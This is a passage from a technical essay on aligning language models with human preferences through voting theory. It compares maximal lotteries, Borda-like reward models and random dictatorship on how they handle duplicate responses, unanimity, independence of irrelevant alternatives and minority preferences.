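so the weight λ is the first country's share of the annotators. A policy that is an unregularized equilibrium for each country separately is also one for the pooled data, whatever the proportions. The same holds if the groups are the workforces of two vendors.

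Exact agreement is most likely when both countries have the same Condorcet winner. If both equilibria are mixed, their probabilities will rarely coincide, though the approximate version helps if one policy does reasonably well in both countries. When the equilibria differ, the pooled result depends on how the countries are weighted. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators in the first country prefer y to y′, but 30 per cent do in the second. The margins for y are 0.2 and −0.4, so y wins the pooled vote only if the first country supplies more than two thirds of the annotators. If it supplies 70 per cent of annotators but half of users, the policy returns y, although weighting the countries by users would favour y′ by 55 to 45.

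Population consistency doesn't determine how much weight each group should get. Halpern and colleagues note that a preference model must generalize from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users, but group sizes in the data can depend on who happened to be hired. A developer who wants to weight groups differently needs to record each annotator's group. Pooled comparisons alone don't determine how common each set of preferences is, so the method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* infers only a range of population distributions that could have produced the comparisons.

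The guarantee also fails if the groups compare different pairs. Suppose one country ranks colours like Ana, Bob and Carla, and another has the reversed rankings. The equilibrium in each is the even mixture. If only the first country compares red with blue, and only the second makes the other two comparisons, then in the pooled data red beats blue, red beats green and green beats blue, each by two to one. Red looks like a Condorcet winner, and the policy always returns it. A reward model fitted to these data would also put red first. Correct pooling would weight the two countries equally in every entry of the matrix, so the margin on every pair would be zero. The developer can do this by estimating a separate matrix for each country and averaging the two, which requires both countries to compare every pair.

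The same problem can occur within one country if each annotator judges only one pair. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the data still estimate the group's preference matrix, which is enough for the merging proof. But if annotators choose their own pairs or skip the difficult ones, different entries of the matrix describe different people.

Single comparisons also can't show whether responses form a block. If half the annotators rank b ≻ x ≻ b′ and half rank b′ ≻ x ≻ b, every pair splits evenly, which can also happen when b and b′ are adjacent in every ranking. The maximal lottery doesn't need this information, because the proof of composition consistency uses only margins. Random dictatorship needs every annotator's favourite, which a single comparison doesn't reveal when there are more than two responses.

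## Duplicate and near-duplicate responses

A developer who samples many answers to one prompt usually gets the same few answers in different words. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to the way a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few meanings and styles. Each answer then appears in versions that differ in wording, length, or the order of the explanation. The number of versions depends on how the developer samples and filters responses as well as on what annotators want. Halpern and colleagues base their argument on how models generate text and give no counts. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle.

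### Copies in the twelve-annotator example

When a reward model ranks responses by Borda score, the ranking can depend on how many versions of each response there are. In the earlier cycle among twelve annotators, a beats b by 9 votes to 3, b beats c by 7 to 5, and c beats a by 8 to 4. Responses a and c therefore win 13 individual comparisons each, and b wins 10. Suppose the language model generates exact copies of one response. Annotators are indifferent between copies, so each copy gets six of the twelve votes against another.

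| Copies added | Wins for a | Wins for b | Wins for c | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 | 13 | a and c tie |
| One of b | 22 | 16 | 18 | a |
| One of a | 19 | 13 | 21 | c |
| Four of c | 29 | 38 | 37 | b |

Adding copies of responses can put any of the three first without any annotator changing their mind. A copy of b gives nine more wins to a but only five to c. A copy of a gives eight more wins to c but only six to a itself. With enough copies of c, even b comes first.

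Because the maximal lottery is cloning consistent, it gives a, b and c total probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in all four cases. When the model duplicates a, for example, b keeps 1/3 and c keeps 1/2, while a and its copy can divide the remaining 1/6 in any way. (A KL penalty complicates this, since the reference policy may give the copy some probability of its own.)

### Copies that are not exact

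Exact clones, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, are rare when many people vote. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found none in 1,070 Scottish council elections, although parties often field several candidates. But of 2,581 small panels in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model, 36.5 per cent had at least one pair of clones, compared with 17.3 per cent for random rankings.

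The maximal lottery's guarantee doesn't extend to near-copies. Suppose 101 annotators compare a with c, and a wins by 51 to 50, so the maximal lottery always returns a. The model then generates a′, a light rewording of a. Fifty annotators rank both versions above c, fifty rank both below c, and the last ranks a ≻ c ≻ a′, so c beats a′ by 51 to 50. If a′ also beats a by 51 to 50, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and each gets probability 1/3. Adding a′ therefore raises c's probability from 0 to 1/3, even though 100 of the 101 annotators rank a and a′ next to each other and a majority prefers a′ to a.

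Delemazure proves that any deterministic rule that follows the majority between two candidates must sometimes violate clone independence for near-copies, however close they are. He suggests that a randomized rule might satisfy a weaker requirement, which limits how much a near-copy can change a candidate's probability based on how close the copy is. The example in his proof shows that maximal lotteries fail this requirement. At first, c beats b by a single vote, so the lottery always returns c. Adding a near-copy of b that beats both b and c by a single vote makes the lottery always return the copy. All but one voter rank b and its copy next to each other, and the number of voters can be as large as we like. Random dictatorship does satisfy the weaker requirement, because a near-copy changes the probability of any unrelated response by at most the share of annotators who don't rank the two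 versions next to each other.

Jumps of this kind need near-ties. Suppose a copy's margin against every other response is within ε of the original's. Take a maximal lottery for the enlarged set and transfer the copy's probability to the original. None of the old responses can beat the resulting lottery by more than ε:

- Against any response other than the original, the transfer changes the lottery's margin by at most ε.
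- Against the original, consider the enlarged lottery's margins against the two versions, averaged in proportion to their probabilities. This average is at least zero, and the contest between the two versions cancels out of it. What remains is within ε of the new lottery's margin against the original. (If neither version has positive probability, there is nothing to transfer.)

A near-copy can therefore only move the lottery to one that was already close to an equilibrium. If the original set has a Condorcet winner that beats every rival by more than ε, the winner keeps all the probability or shares it only with its copy. Mixed lotteries can also be stable. In the twelve-annotator example, suppose a′ beats a, has the same margin as a against b, and loses to c by 0.31 instead of 0.33. Then a′ replaces a, and the lottery changes only from (0.17, 0.33, 0.50) to about (0.17, 0.32, 0.51).

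This clarifies a remark by Halpern and colleagues that arbitrarily close copies can affect the lottery. However close we require copies to be, some population exists in which a copy that close has a large effect. But for any one population with a unique maximal lottery, copies that are close enough have little effect. When the lottery jumps, little win rate is lost, because annotators were almost evenly split. The change could still matter a lot to a reader, since two answers that split the vote evenly may give opposite advice.

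Some copies are harmless however much they differ from the original. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) extends the rule to cases where preferences are known only to lie within some set. It shows that the extended rule is unaffected by "weaker clones", which are indistinguishable from an existing option or strictly inferior to it, such as an old checkpoint of a model on a leaderboard. Similarly, under the ordinary rule, if a copy does no better than the original against any response, including the original itself, then a lottery that doesn't lose to the original can't lose to the copy. The rewording a′ was not a weaker clone, because it beat a. Borda scores lack this protection, since adding a poor copy of b can raise a's score more than c's.

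Delemazure also measured how often near-copies matter in practice. In the five-person panels, he removed one statement from each pair that exactly one person separated. The result satisfied clone independence for 71 per cent of these pairs under Borda's rule and 83 per cent under Ranked Pairs, a deterministic rule that uses majority margins and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. For exact copies, the figures were 91 and 100 per cent. He did not test maximal lotteries, but they agree with Ranked Pairs whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

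### Reweighting the reward model

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a corresponding property for reward models. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. They assume that nearby responses have similar value for every annotator and that the data match the population's preferences exactly. Let r be the rewards before a new response x′ is added, and r′ the rewards afterwards. A method is robust to approximate clones if for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0 there is a distance ε > 0 such that, whenever x′ lies within ε of an existing response x,

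|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r′(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ for every existing response z

This is stricter than clone independence in voting, because it protects every score and not just the winner.

Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails the test, even with the usual penalty on large rewards. The proof uses a population in which 40 per cent of annotators tend to rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 30 per cent c ≻ a ≻ b and 30 per cent b ≻ c ≻ a. Each annotator chooses at random, with odds favouring the higher-ranked response by ten to one between neighbours and a hundred to one between top and bottom. Each response's probabilities of winning against a, b and c, counting one half against itself, add up to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c raises these totals to 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for c. The fitted rewards have the same order as the totals, so the copy moves the top reward from a to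 b. No choice of ε can prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from c. The maximal lottery for this population gives a and c about 0.42 each and b about 0.15, with or without the copy.

Procaccia and colleagues repair the method by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. The weight w(x) is the share of the whole response space that lies nearer to x than to any other candidate. Fitting then minimizes

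−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

where σ is the logistic function, the first sum runs over pairs of candidates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. In one example, the response space is a square with candidates at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A new candidate at (0.9, 1) takes a weight of 0.395, leaving its neighbour at (1, 1) with only 0.025. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted method is robust to approximate clones.

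Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the difference with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With standard fitting, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it when the data included additional near-copies. The weighted method gave similar rewards in both cases. They built the data to expose the problem, and they say that the study doesn't show how common it is.

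The weighted method still ranks responses by average win rate, but the average now depends on the weights. For the twelve annotators, equal weights for a, b and c restore the original tie between a and c, and dividing a's weight between a and its copy preserves that tie. Other weights can change the winner. For example, b comes first if c has more than half of the total weight and a has less than a sixth. The weights depend on the developer's choice of embedding, distance measure and response space. Halpern and colleagues say this shifts the burden from detecting duplicates to specifying when responses count as close.

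A maximal lottery handles exact copies without a measure of distance, but it has no general guarantee for near-copies. The weighted method has such a guarantee for rewards, but the guarantee doesn't fully carry over to the policy. If two rewards are almost equal, a small change can reverse their order, and a policy that only maximizes reward then switches completely from one response to the other.

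### Who gains from extra candidates

People can also add copies deliberately. Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced independence of clones in 1987, recalls winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Someone who wants a to win among the twelve annotators could submit a second copy of b, which a beats easily. This could help a under Borda's rule, but it would not change a's chance of winning under the maximal lottery.

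Berker and colleagues study such strategic nomination for deterministic rules. Several of these, including instant-runoff voting and Schulze's rule (another method based on majority margins), are independent of clones but not composition consistent. One version of Ranked Pairs is composition consistent, but it breaks ties by consulting one fixed voter and so doesn't treat all voters equally. Berker and colleagues also show that any rule that treats candidates equally can be made composition consistent by choosing among blocks first and then within the winning block. The modified rule keeps properties such as Condorcet consistency, but it differs from the original only when the profile contains exact blocks.

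The two axioms give candidates different incentives to run. In Berker and colleagues' model, each candidate decides whether to run and prefers the winner to be as close to them as possible. The distance between two candidates depends on the size of the smallest block that contains both. In the earlier version of the twelve-annotator example where c is split into c₁ and c₂, if the candidate with the most first places wins, a wins with four, ahead of c₁ with three and c₂ with two. If c₂ withdrew, c₁ would win with five, so c₂ does better by withdrawing.

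With a rule that is independent of clones, running is a dominant strategy: it is at least as good as withdrawing, whatever the others do. But a candidate may not see this without some reasoning. Under instant-runoff voting, for example, c₁ might worry that a will withdraw and b will win, and might hope that c₂ will win if c₁ stays out. These outcomes depend on different choices by the other candidates, so they give c₁ no reason to withdraw.

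A composition-consistent rule can remove the doubt by choosing the winning block before its members decide whether to run. When c₁ decides, block c has already won, so the worst result of running is that c₂ wins, which is also the best result of withdrawing. Running is therefore obviously dominant, which is stronger than ordinary dominance because it requires an action's worst outcome to be at least as good as the best outcome of any other action.

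The people or companies that supply responses may have preferences about which response wins. The maximal lottery is random, so Berker and colleagues' theorems don't apply to it directly, but it offers similar protection. Withdrawing c₂ would transfer its probability of 1/2 to c₁ and leave a and b unchanged, so a supplier who likes c₂ best has no reason to withdraw it. Manipulation is still possible when there are near-ties. In the example with 101 annotators, a supporter of c could gain a third of the probability by submitting a′, though they would need to know in detail how people will vote.

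### Deviation ratings

Copies can also distort leaderboards. Users choose the prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it. Exact copies don't affect Nash averaging, which rates agents by their results against an equilibrium, but the method works only for two-player zero-sum games. Deviation ratings are also unaffected by exact copies, and they work for games with any number of players, including games that aren't zero-sum.

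The method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a strategy for every player from a joint distribution and no player can expect to gain by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to a fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the expected gain from committing to it, which is never positive. Among all such equilibria, the method makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats the step for the remaining strategies. A copy of a strategy has the same gain as the original, so adding it doesn't change the maximum at any step.

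Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, by treating two models and a task as the three players in a game. The task player's payoff rises with the gap between the models' scores. In data from August 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, each with different strengths.

In a two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings equal Nash averaging up to a constant. When the preference game has a unique equilibrium, a response's rating is its expected margin against the maximal lottery. In the example with c₁ and c₂, responses a, b and c₂ are rated zero, and c₁ is rated −1/4. The ratings show that c₁ is inferior, but not that the lottery returns c₂ three times as often as a. A developer can use the ratings to compare responses or models, but still needs the lottery as a target for training a policy.

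## Unanimity and irrelevant alternatives compared with reward models

Adding copies of a response can change which response a reward model scores highest, because the model's fitted scores rank responses by Borda score. The proof of this ranking also shows how a reward model handles unanimous preferences and options that few people want.

### Why fitted rewards follow Borda scores

Fix a prompt, and let D(y) be the probability that response y comes up in a comparison. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, Bradley–Terry fitting minimizes

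L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(y′) P(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)), summed over all y and y′

where σ is the logistic function. Halpern and colleagues differentiate this loss with respect to the reward of a single response:

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], summed over all z

At a minimum this derivative is zero, so every response y that comes up in comparisons satisfies

Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z)

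The right-hand side is y's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the average win rate the fitted model predicts for y. The fit therefore matches each response's average win rate, even if it mispredicts individual pairs. If we replace r(y) on the left with a variable t, we get a function that increases with t and is the same for every response. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

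The proof assumes that the rewards that minimize the loss are finite. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows. A penalty on large rewards keeps them finite, and it preserves the Borda order if all responses come up equally often. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for average win rates back to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on paired comparisons in the 1920s.

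### Five annotators and three colours

In the earlier example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red ≻ green ≻ blue and three rank blue ≻ red ≻ green. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two. Solving the equations above gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's and blue a reward 1.24 higher than green's. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
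|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

Red's average win rate is 70 per cent in both columns, but the model wrongly predicts that red beats blue. The reward-maximizing policy therefore returns red, while the maximal lottery returns blue, which two people rank last.

If we remove green, 60 per cent of the remaining comparisons favour blue. Blue's reward is then 0.41 higher than red's, and the reward-maximizing policy switches to blue, though no one's preferences have changed. The maximal lottery is blue with or without green. Red has the higher Borda score only if green makes up more than a fifth of the comparison responses.

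Some developers avoid this problem, perhaps unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. An unrestricted reward model fitted to these labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. That rule puts blue first here and always puts a Condorcet winner first.

### The experiment with Gemma

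Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They prompted the model to state its favourite colour, ending the prompt just before the colour word. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and one person at random and recording which colour that person preferred.

They trained one copy of the model as a reward model and a second copy to maximize the first copy's reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A third copy learned by the self-play method of *A Minimaximalist Approach*, described earlier. They used no KL penalty in training either policy.

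| Population | Reward model with PPO | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five annotators, three colours | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the cycle, small errors in the fitted rewards broke the three-way tie, and with no penalty to restrain it, PPO put all the probability on one colour.

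The results match the theory, but the test was easy. It used a single question with one-word answers, so neither method had to generalize to new prompts or longer texts. The test was also uneven, because the reward model had to learn from the comparisons while the self-play method looked up the exact share of the dataset that preferred each colour. A developer working with open-ended text can't look up these shares and must train a preference model, which makes errors of its own.

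To help the self-play policy explore, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also replaced 10 per cent of each batch with an even sample of the three colours. These forced samples don't explain why the policy chose blue. By the same calculation as for the reward model, red does better than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the batch. If the rest of the batch were all blue, that would take more than 60 per cent forced samples. The even split in the cycle is weaker evidence, because the self-play runs also had an increased entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability and so favours an even split anyway. The cycle among twelve annotators would be a better test because its equilibrium is uneven, at 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

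For evidence on realistic text, Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite two earlier summarization studies in which game-based methods did better than reward-based ones, as judged by a language model. Those studies measured overall quality and did not test whether the methods satisfy particular axioms.

### Unanimous preferences

If every annotator prefers x to y, a policy should not return y when it could return x. The maximal lottery satisfies this requirement, which economists call Pareto efficiency. Suppose a maximal lottery p gives y a positive probability, and let q be the lottery that returns x whenever p would have returned y. Since p ties with itself, q's expected margin against p is

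qᵀMp = p(y) Σ p(z) [M(x, z) − M(y, z)], summed over all z

Anyone who prefers y to some z also prefers x to z, so no term in the sum is negative. The term for z = y is p(y) × 1, because everyone prefers x to y. The margin is therefore at least p(y)², which is positive, so q beats p and p can't be maximal.

An unrestricted reward model also satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, then x does at least as well as y against every other response and beats y head-to-head, so x has the higher Borda score.

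The guarantee weakens quickly away from the exact equilibrium. Suppose 57 per cent of annotators rank z ≻ x ≻ y and 43 per cent rank x ≻ y ≻ z. A policy that returns z 86 per cent of the time and y 14 per cent of the time loses at most 51 per cent of the time to any opponent, even though every annotator prefers x to y. The proof still limits how often a near-equilibrium policy can return y, because its strongest opponent must win by a margin of at least p(y)².

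A lottery can also be inefficient even if it never returns a dominated response. Suppose three equal groups of annotators have different favourites, a, b and d, and everyone ranks c second. Random dictatorship returns a, b and d with probability 1/3 each. Each annotator prefers c to the returned response with probability 2/3, so by that standard everyone would rather have c for certain. The maximal lottery always returns c, the Condorcet winner.

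Brandl and Brandt apply Pareto efficiency to whole lotteries. Their condition excludes a lottery p if every annotator finds some other lottery q at least as good and at least one annotator finds q better. An annotator finds q better if, when one response is drawn from each lottery, the one they rank higher is more likely to come from q than from p. Averaging these comparisons over annotators gives q a positive margin against p, so p cannot be a maximal lottery.

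Therefore, no other lottery stochastically dominates a maximal lottery for everyone. A lottery q stochastically dominates p for an annotator if, at every position in their ranking, q is at least as likely as p to return something at or above that position. Every utility function that fits the ranking then gives q at least as high an average utility as p. Without such dominance, everyone can still prefer another lottery under some utility functions. If each annotator in the last example assigns a utility of 1 to their favourite, 0.1 to c and zero to the rest, everyone's average utility is 1/3 under random dictatorship and 0.1 under the maximal lottery.

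### Reward models with restricted features

Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one response's reward also changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of feature values. They prove that fitting them with Bradley–Terry can violate unanimity, even if each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

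A small example uses the same idea. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and there are four responses:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0.877 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1.005 | 0.872 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.369 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two annotators give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4, so they rank a′ ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c. A third dislikes detail, doesn't care about warmth, and ranks c ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. All three prefer a′ to a. If each pair comes up equally often, the fitted weights are about 0.51 for detail and −0.14 for warmth, though no annotator dislikes warmth. The policy that maximizes the fitted reward always returns a. An unrestricted fit would put a′ first, and the maximal lottery always returns a′.

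This mistake occurs because a and a′ are so similar that reversing them adds almost nothing to the loss. Most of the loss comes from pairs that are far apart, and the annotators disagree on all of those. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, such disagreement penalizes large rewards in either direction, which limits the overall size of the weights. Pairs that are common or far apart have the most influence on how the weights are distributed within that limit.

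The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers a broad class of convex losses, not just the Bradley–Terry one. Fitting to majority labels doesn't guarantee unanimity either, because every linear rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise vote can violate it. Ge and colleagues propose a method that fills a ranking from the top, picking at each position the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This method needs a linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences, and one always exists if the annotators' rankings are linear. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the original impossibility proof contains a wrong parameter value, which can be corrected without changing the theorem.

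More flexible rewards don't remove the problem entirely. *Enforcing Axioms* extends the failure to polynomials of any fixed degree, and to networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. The polynomial counterexample needs only three annotators and two features, but d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. So a flexible enough model can handle any given set of responses, but for every fixed degree the fit fails on some set.

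The choice of comparisons also matters. *Enforcing Axioms* proves that linear rewards respect unanimity in an idealized setting where the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions in feature space. Even then, the rewards can contradict majority preferences.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow a small correction to each response's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. In the example, adding 0.006 to the reward of a′ is enough to put it first. But the corrections apply only to responses in the training data, so a developer can use only the linear part of the reward on new responses. A second method therefore also tries to reduce the linear part's errors. On a dataset of human deliberation, this linear reward violated 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry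 fit.

### Preference models and restricted policies

Nash learning can inherit the same fault from its preference model. Suppose the model predicts choices from weighted differences in features, as P(y ≻ y′) = σ(θ·(x − x′)), where x and x′ are the feature values of y and y′. This is the linear reward model written as a preference model. It predicts that a narrowly beats a′, so the equilibrium policy always returns a.

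A network that reads both responses together can represent more patterns of preference, but its design does not guarantee unanimity. The efficiency proof for maximal lotteries relies on two facts about the margins when everyone prefers x to y: x beats y, and x does at least as well as y against every other response. A learned model can get the first right and the second wrong. Suppose it correctly predicts that everyone prefers a′ to a, but also that a beats b and b beats a′, each by a margin of 0.02. No population with consistent rankings could have these margins. By the rule for three-way cycles, the equilibrium returns a about 2 per cent of the time.

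A policy with limited flexibility can violate unanimity even if the preference model is perfect. For example, the model described earlier must answer two prompts in the same style. If everyone wants a formal answer to the more common prompt and a casual answer to the other, the equilibrium policy always answers formally, and so does the policy that maximizes an accurate reward. A weaker guarantee still holds. If everyone prefers one available policy's answers to another's at every prompt, a maximal lottery over policies never uses the worse policy. The proof is the same as for single responses, with margins averaged over prompts.

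### What independence can mean

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and they note the opposite claim in another paper. The two papers define the property differently.

Arrow's condition, introduced earlier, concerns changes in people's rankings of a fixed set of options. Suppose the two annotators in the five-person example who rank green second move it to last place. Blue now wins eight comparisons and red wins seven, so the order of their fitted rewards reverses. The condition rules this out because no one has changed how they rank red against blue.

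R. Duncan Luce's condition requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The Bradley–Terry formula satisfies this condition when we extend it to larger sets by making each probability proportional to e^r(y) with fixed rewards. The condition can be undesirable when options are near duplicates. If people choose "dog" and "cat" equally often and we add "feline" as a synonym for "cat", the ratio of "dog" to "cat" must stay at one to one. If "cat" and "feline" are equally likely, the probability of "dog" then falls from a half to a third. The maximal lottery violates Luce's condition. With the twelve annotators' preferences, it returns a and b in the ratio 1 to 2, but without c it always returns a.

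Contraction consistency requires that a lottery chosen from a large set also be chosen from any smaller set that still contains every response the lottery can select. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because their margins against the remaining responses are still at least zero. They also satisfy the converse, expansion consistency, which requires that a lottery chosen from each of two sets also be chosen from their union. In the five-person example, Borda's rule violates contraction consistency because it chooses red from three colours but not from red and blue alone.

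Whether a reward model fails in this way depends on how a developer uses it. Brandl and Brandt, following Amartya Sen, distinguish two versions of Borda's rule. The broad version scores all options once, then picks the available option with the highest score. It satisfies contraction, but its choice between red and blue can depend on opinions about green even when green isn't available. The narrow version recalculates the scores for each set of available options, which removes that dependence but violates contraction. A developer who trains one reward model and uses it on many sets of candidates follows the broad version.

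### The Arrow-type theorem

Brandl and Brandt's uniqueness theorem applies Arrow's kind of independence to lotteries. Society's preferences among lotteries over a set of responses may depend only on individuals' preferences among those same lotteries. The theorem also makes assumptions about preferences, both individual and social:

- **Continuity.** Small changes to two lotteries don't reverse a strict preference between them.
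- **Convexity.** If two lotteries are better than q, so is every mixture of them, and likewise for lotteries that are worse than q or no better or worse.
- **Symmetry.** This technical condition makes the strength of a preference for p over q equal and opposite to that for q over p.

Such preferences can be described by a function φ(p, q) that is linear in each lottery, changes sign when p and q are swapped, and is positive exactly when p is preferred to q. Standard expected utility is the special case where φ(p, q) is the average utility of p minus that of q.

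The theorem also requires the set of possible preferences to treat all responses alike, include complete indifference, and contain the reverse of every preference in it. For any preferences over up to four responses, it must also be possible to rank some further response below all of those responses.

If there are at least four responses, an anonymous procedure can satisfy Pareto efficiency and independence only if φ takes the values 1, 0 and −1 between single responses. People must then compare two lotteries by which is more likely to give the response they prefer, with no extra weight for strong preferences. If there are at least five responses, every procedure that satisfies the two axioms on such preferences adds up the individual functions with positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal, so the sum is proportional to pᵀMq.

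An example from Brandl and Brandt shows why strength of preference conflicts with independence. Suppose society ranks options by the sum of people's utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1. One person gives three options utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3. Yet both people still rank the first two options as before, and so have the same preferences among lotteries over just those two. The first person's view of the second option has changed only relative to the third.

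Comparing lotteries by the chance of a better response can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose someone ranks a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and faces three lotteries. The first gives c for certain, the second gives a with probability 2/5 and d with 3/5, and the third gives b with probability 3/5 and d with 2/5. This person prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Brandl and Brandt cite an extensive 2018 experiment in which people's choices formed such cycles, and they argue that transitivity is not essential to rational choice. Anyone who disagrees has a reason to reject the theorem's assumptions.

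### When a new response helps an old one

The theorem concerns society's preferences between lotteries, and these preferences can satisfy independence even when the probabilities in the chosen lottery change. If Ana, Bob and Carla choose between red and blue, two of them prefer red, so the maximal lottery always returns red. Adding green creates the cycle and gives each colour probability 1/3. Blue's probability rises from 0 because blue beats green and green beats red. Everyone still ranks red and blue as before, and the social preference for red over blue is unchanged.

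Maura-Rivero and colleagues concluded from their second experiment that maximal-lottery methods satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. In that experiment, they added green to a choice that already had a Condorcet winner, which green did not beat. If they had removed green from the cycle in their third experiment, the probabilities of red and blue should have changed.

*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) calls a rule regular if adding an option never raises an existing option's probability. Random dictatorship is regular, because a new response can only take probability from the responses it replaces as someone's favourite. When candidates arrive one at a time and a rejected candidate can't return, a regular rule can still produce its usual probabilities by either keeping the current choice or switching to the newcomer. The maximal lottery can't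 do this in the colour example, because it has already rejected blue when green arrives.

No rule that follows the majority between two responses can be regular. In a three-way cycle, each colour loses to one of the others, so it has probability zero when only it and the colour that beats it are available. Regularity would keep all three probabilities at zero when all three colours are available, but they have to add up to one. Random dictatorship avoids this contradiction because it doesn't follow the majority. When only red and blue are available, it returns blue a third of the time.

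## Treatment of minority preferences

Suppose 51 per cent of annotators prefer y to y′ and 49 per cent prefer y′ to y. The maximal lottery always returns y, so the 49 per cent never get the response they prefer. Random dictatorship would return y′ 49 per cent of the time. A policy that maximizes a fitted reward also always returns y, so with two responses equilibrium training does no more for a minority than reward maximization does. If just over 1 per cent of annotators switched their preference from y to y′, both policies would always return y′.

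### Shares in a cycle

When majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery mixes, but its probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. The twelve annotators of the earlier example show this:

| Response | Share who rank it first | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4/12 | 1/6 |
| b | 3/12 | 1/3 |
| c | 5/12 | 1/2 |

Response b has the fewest first places, yet the lottery returns it twice as often as a. If annotators hold only the three rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b, as they do here, the earlier rule for three-way cycles becomes

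p_a = 1 − 2w_c, p_b = 1 − 2w_a, p_c = 1 − 2w_b

where w is the share of annotators who rank a response first. A response's probability therefore depends on the size of the group behind the response that beats it. Suppose 49 per cent of annotators hold the first ranking, 2 per cent the second and 49 per cent the third. The lottery returns c 96 per cent of the time, and a and b 2 per cent each. The supporters of a and c are equally numerous, but those of c get their favourite 48 times as often.

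Extra support can even reduce a response's probability. Suppose two annotators join the twelve, one who ranks a ≻ b ≻ c and one who ranks c ≻ b ≻ a. They cancel out, so the majorities remain six, two and four votes. If the second annotator then moves a above b, a's majority over b grows to eight votes, but a's probability falls from 1/6 to 1/7. The larger majority also lowers b's probability, and c's rises. Voting theorists call this a violation of monotonicity.

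### Mixing without the minority's favourite

Liu and colleagues say that a policy suppresses minority preferences if it always gives the same response. In their model of random rankings, the equilibrium policy usually randomizes among several responses, so they conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularization.

A policy can mix several responses without including the one a minority wants. For example, suppose there are 99 annotators, of whom a third rank a ≻ b ≻ c, a third b ≻ c ≻ a, and a third c ≻ a ≻ b. In each third, 16 annotators rank a fourth response, d, above the other three, and 17 rank it below them. So 48 annotators rank d first, while a, b and c have 17 first places each. But d loses to each of the others by 51 votes to 48, which leaves it outside the Smith set. The maximal lottery mixes a, b and c evenly and never returns d, so almost half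 of the annotators never get their favorite response.

The argument also has no force when a Condorcet winner exists, as it does in nearly all the elections counted earlier.

### Majority rule or compromise

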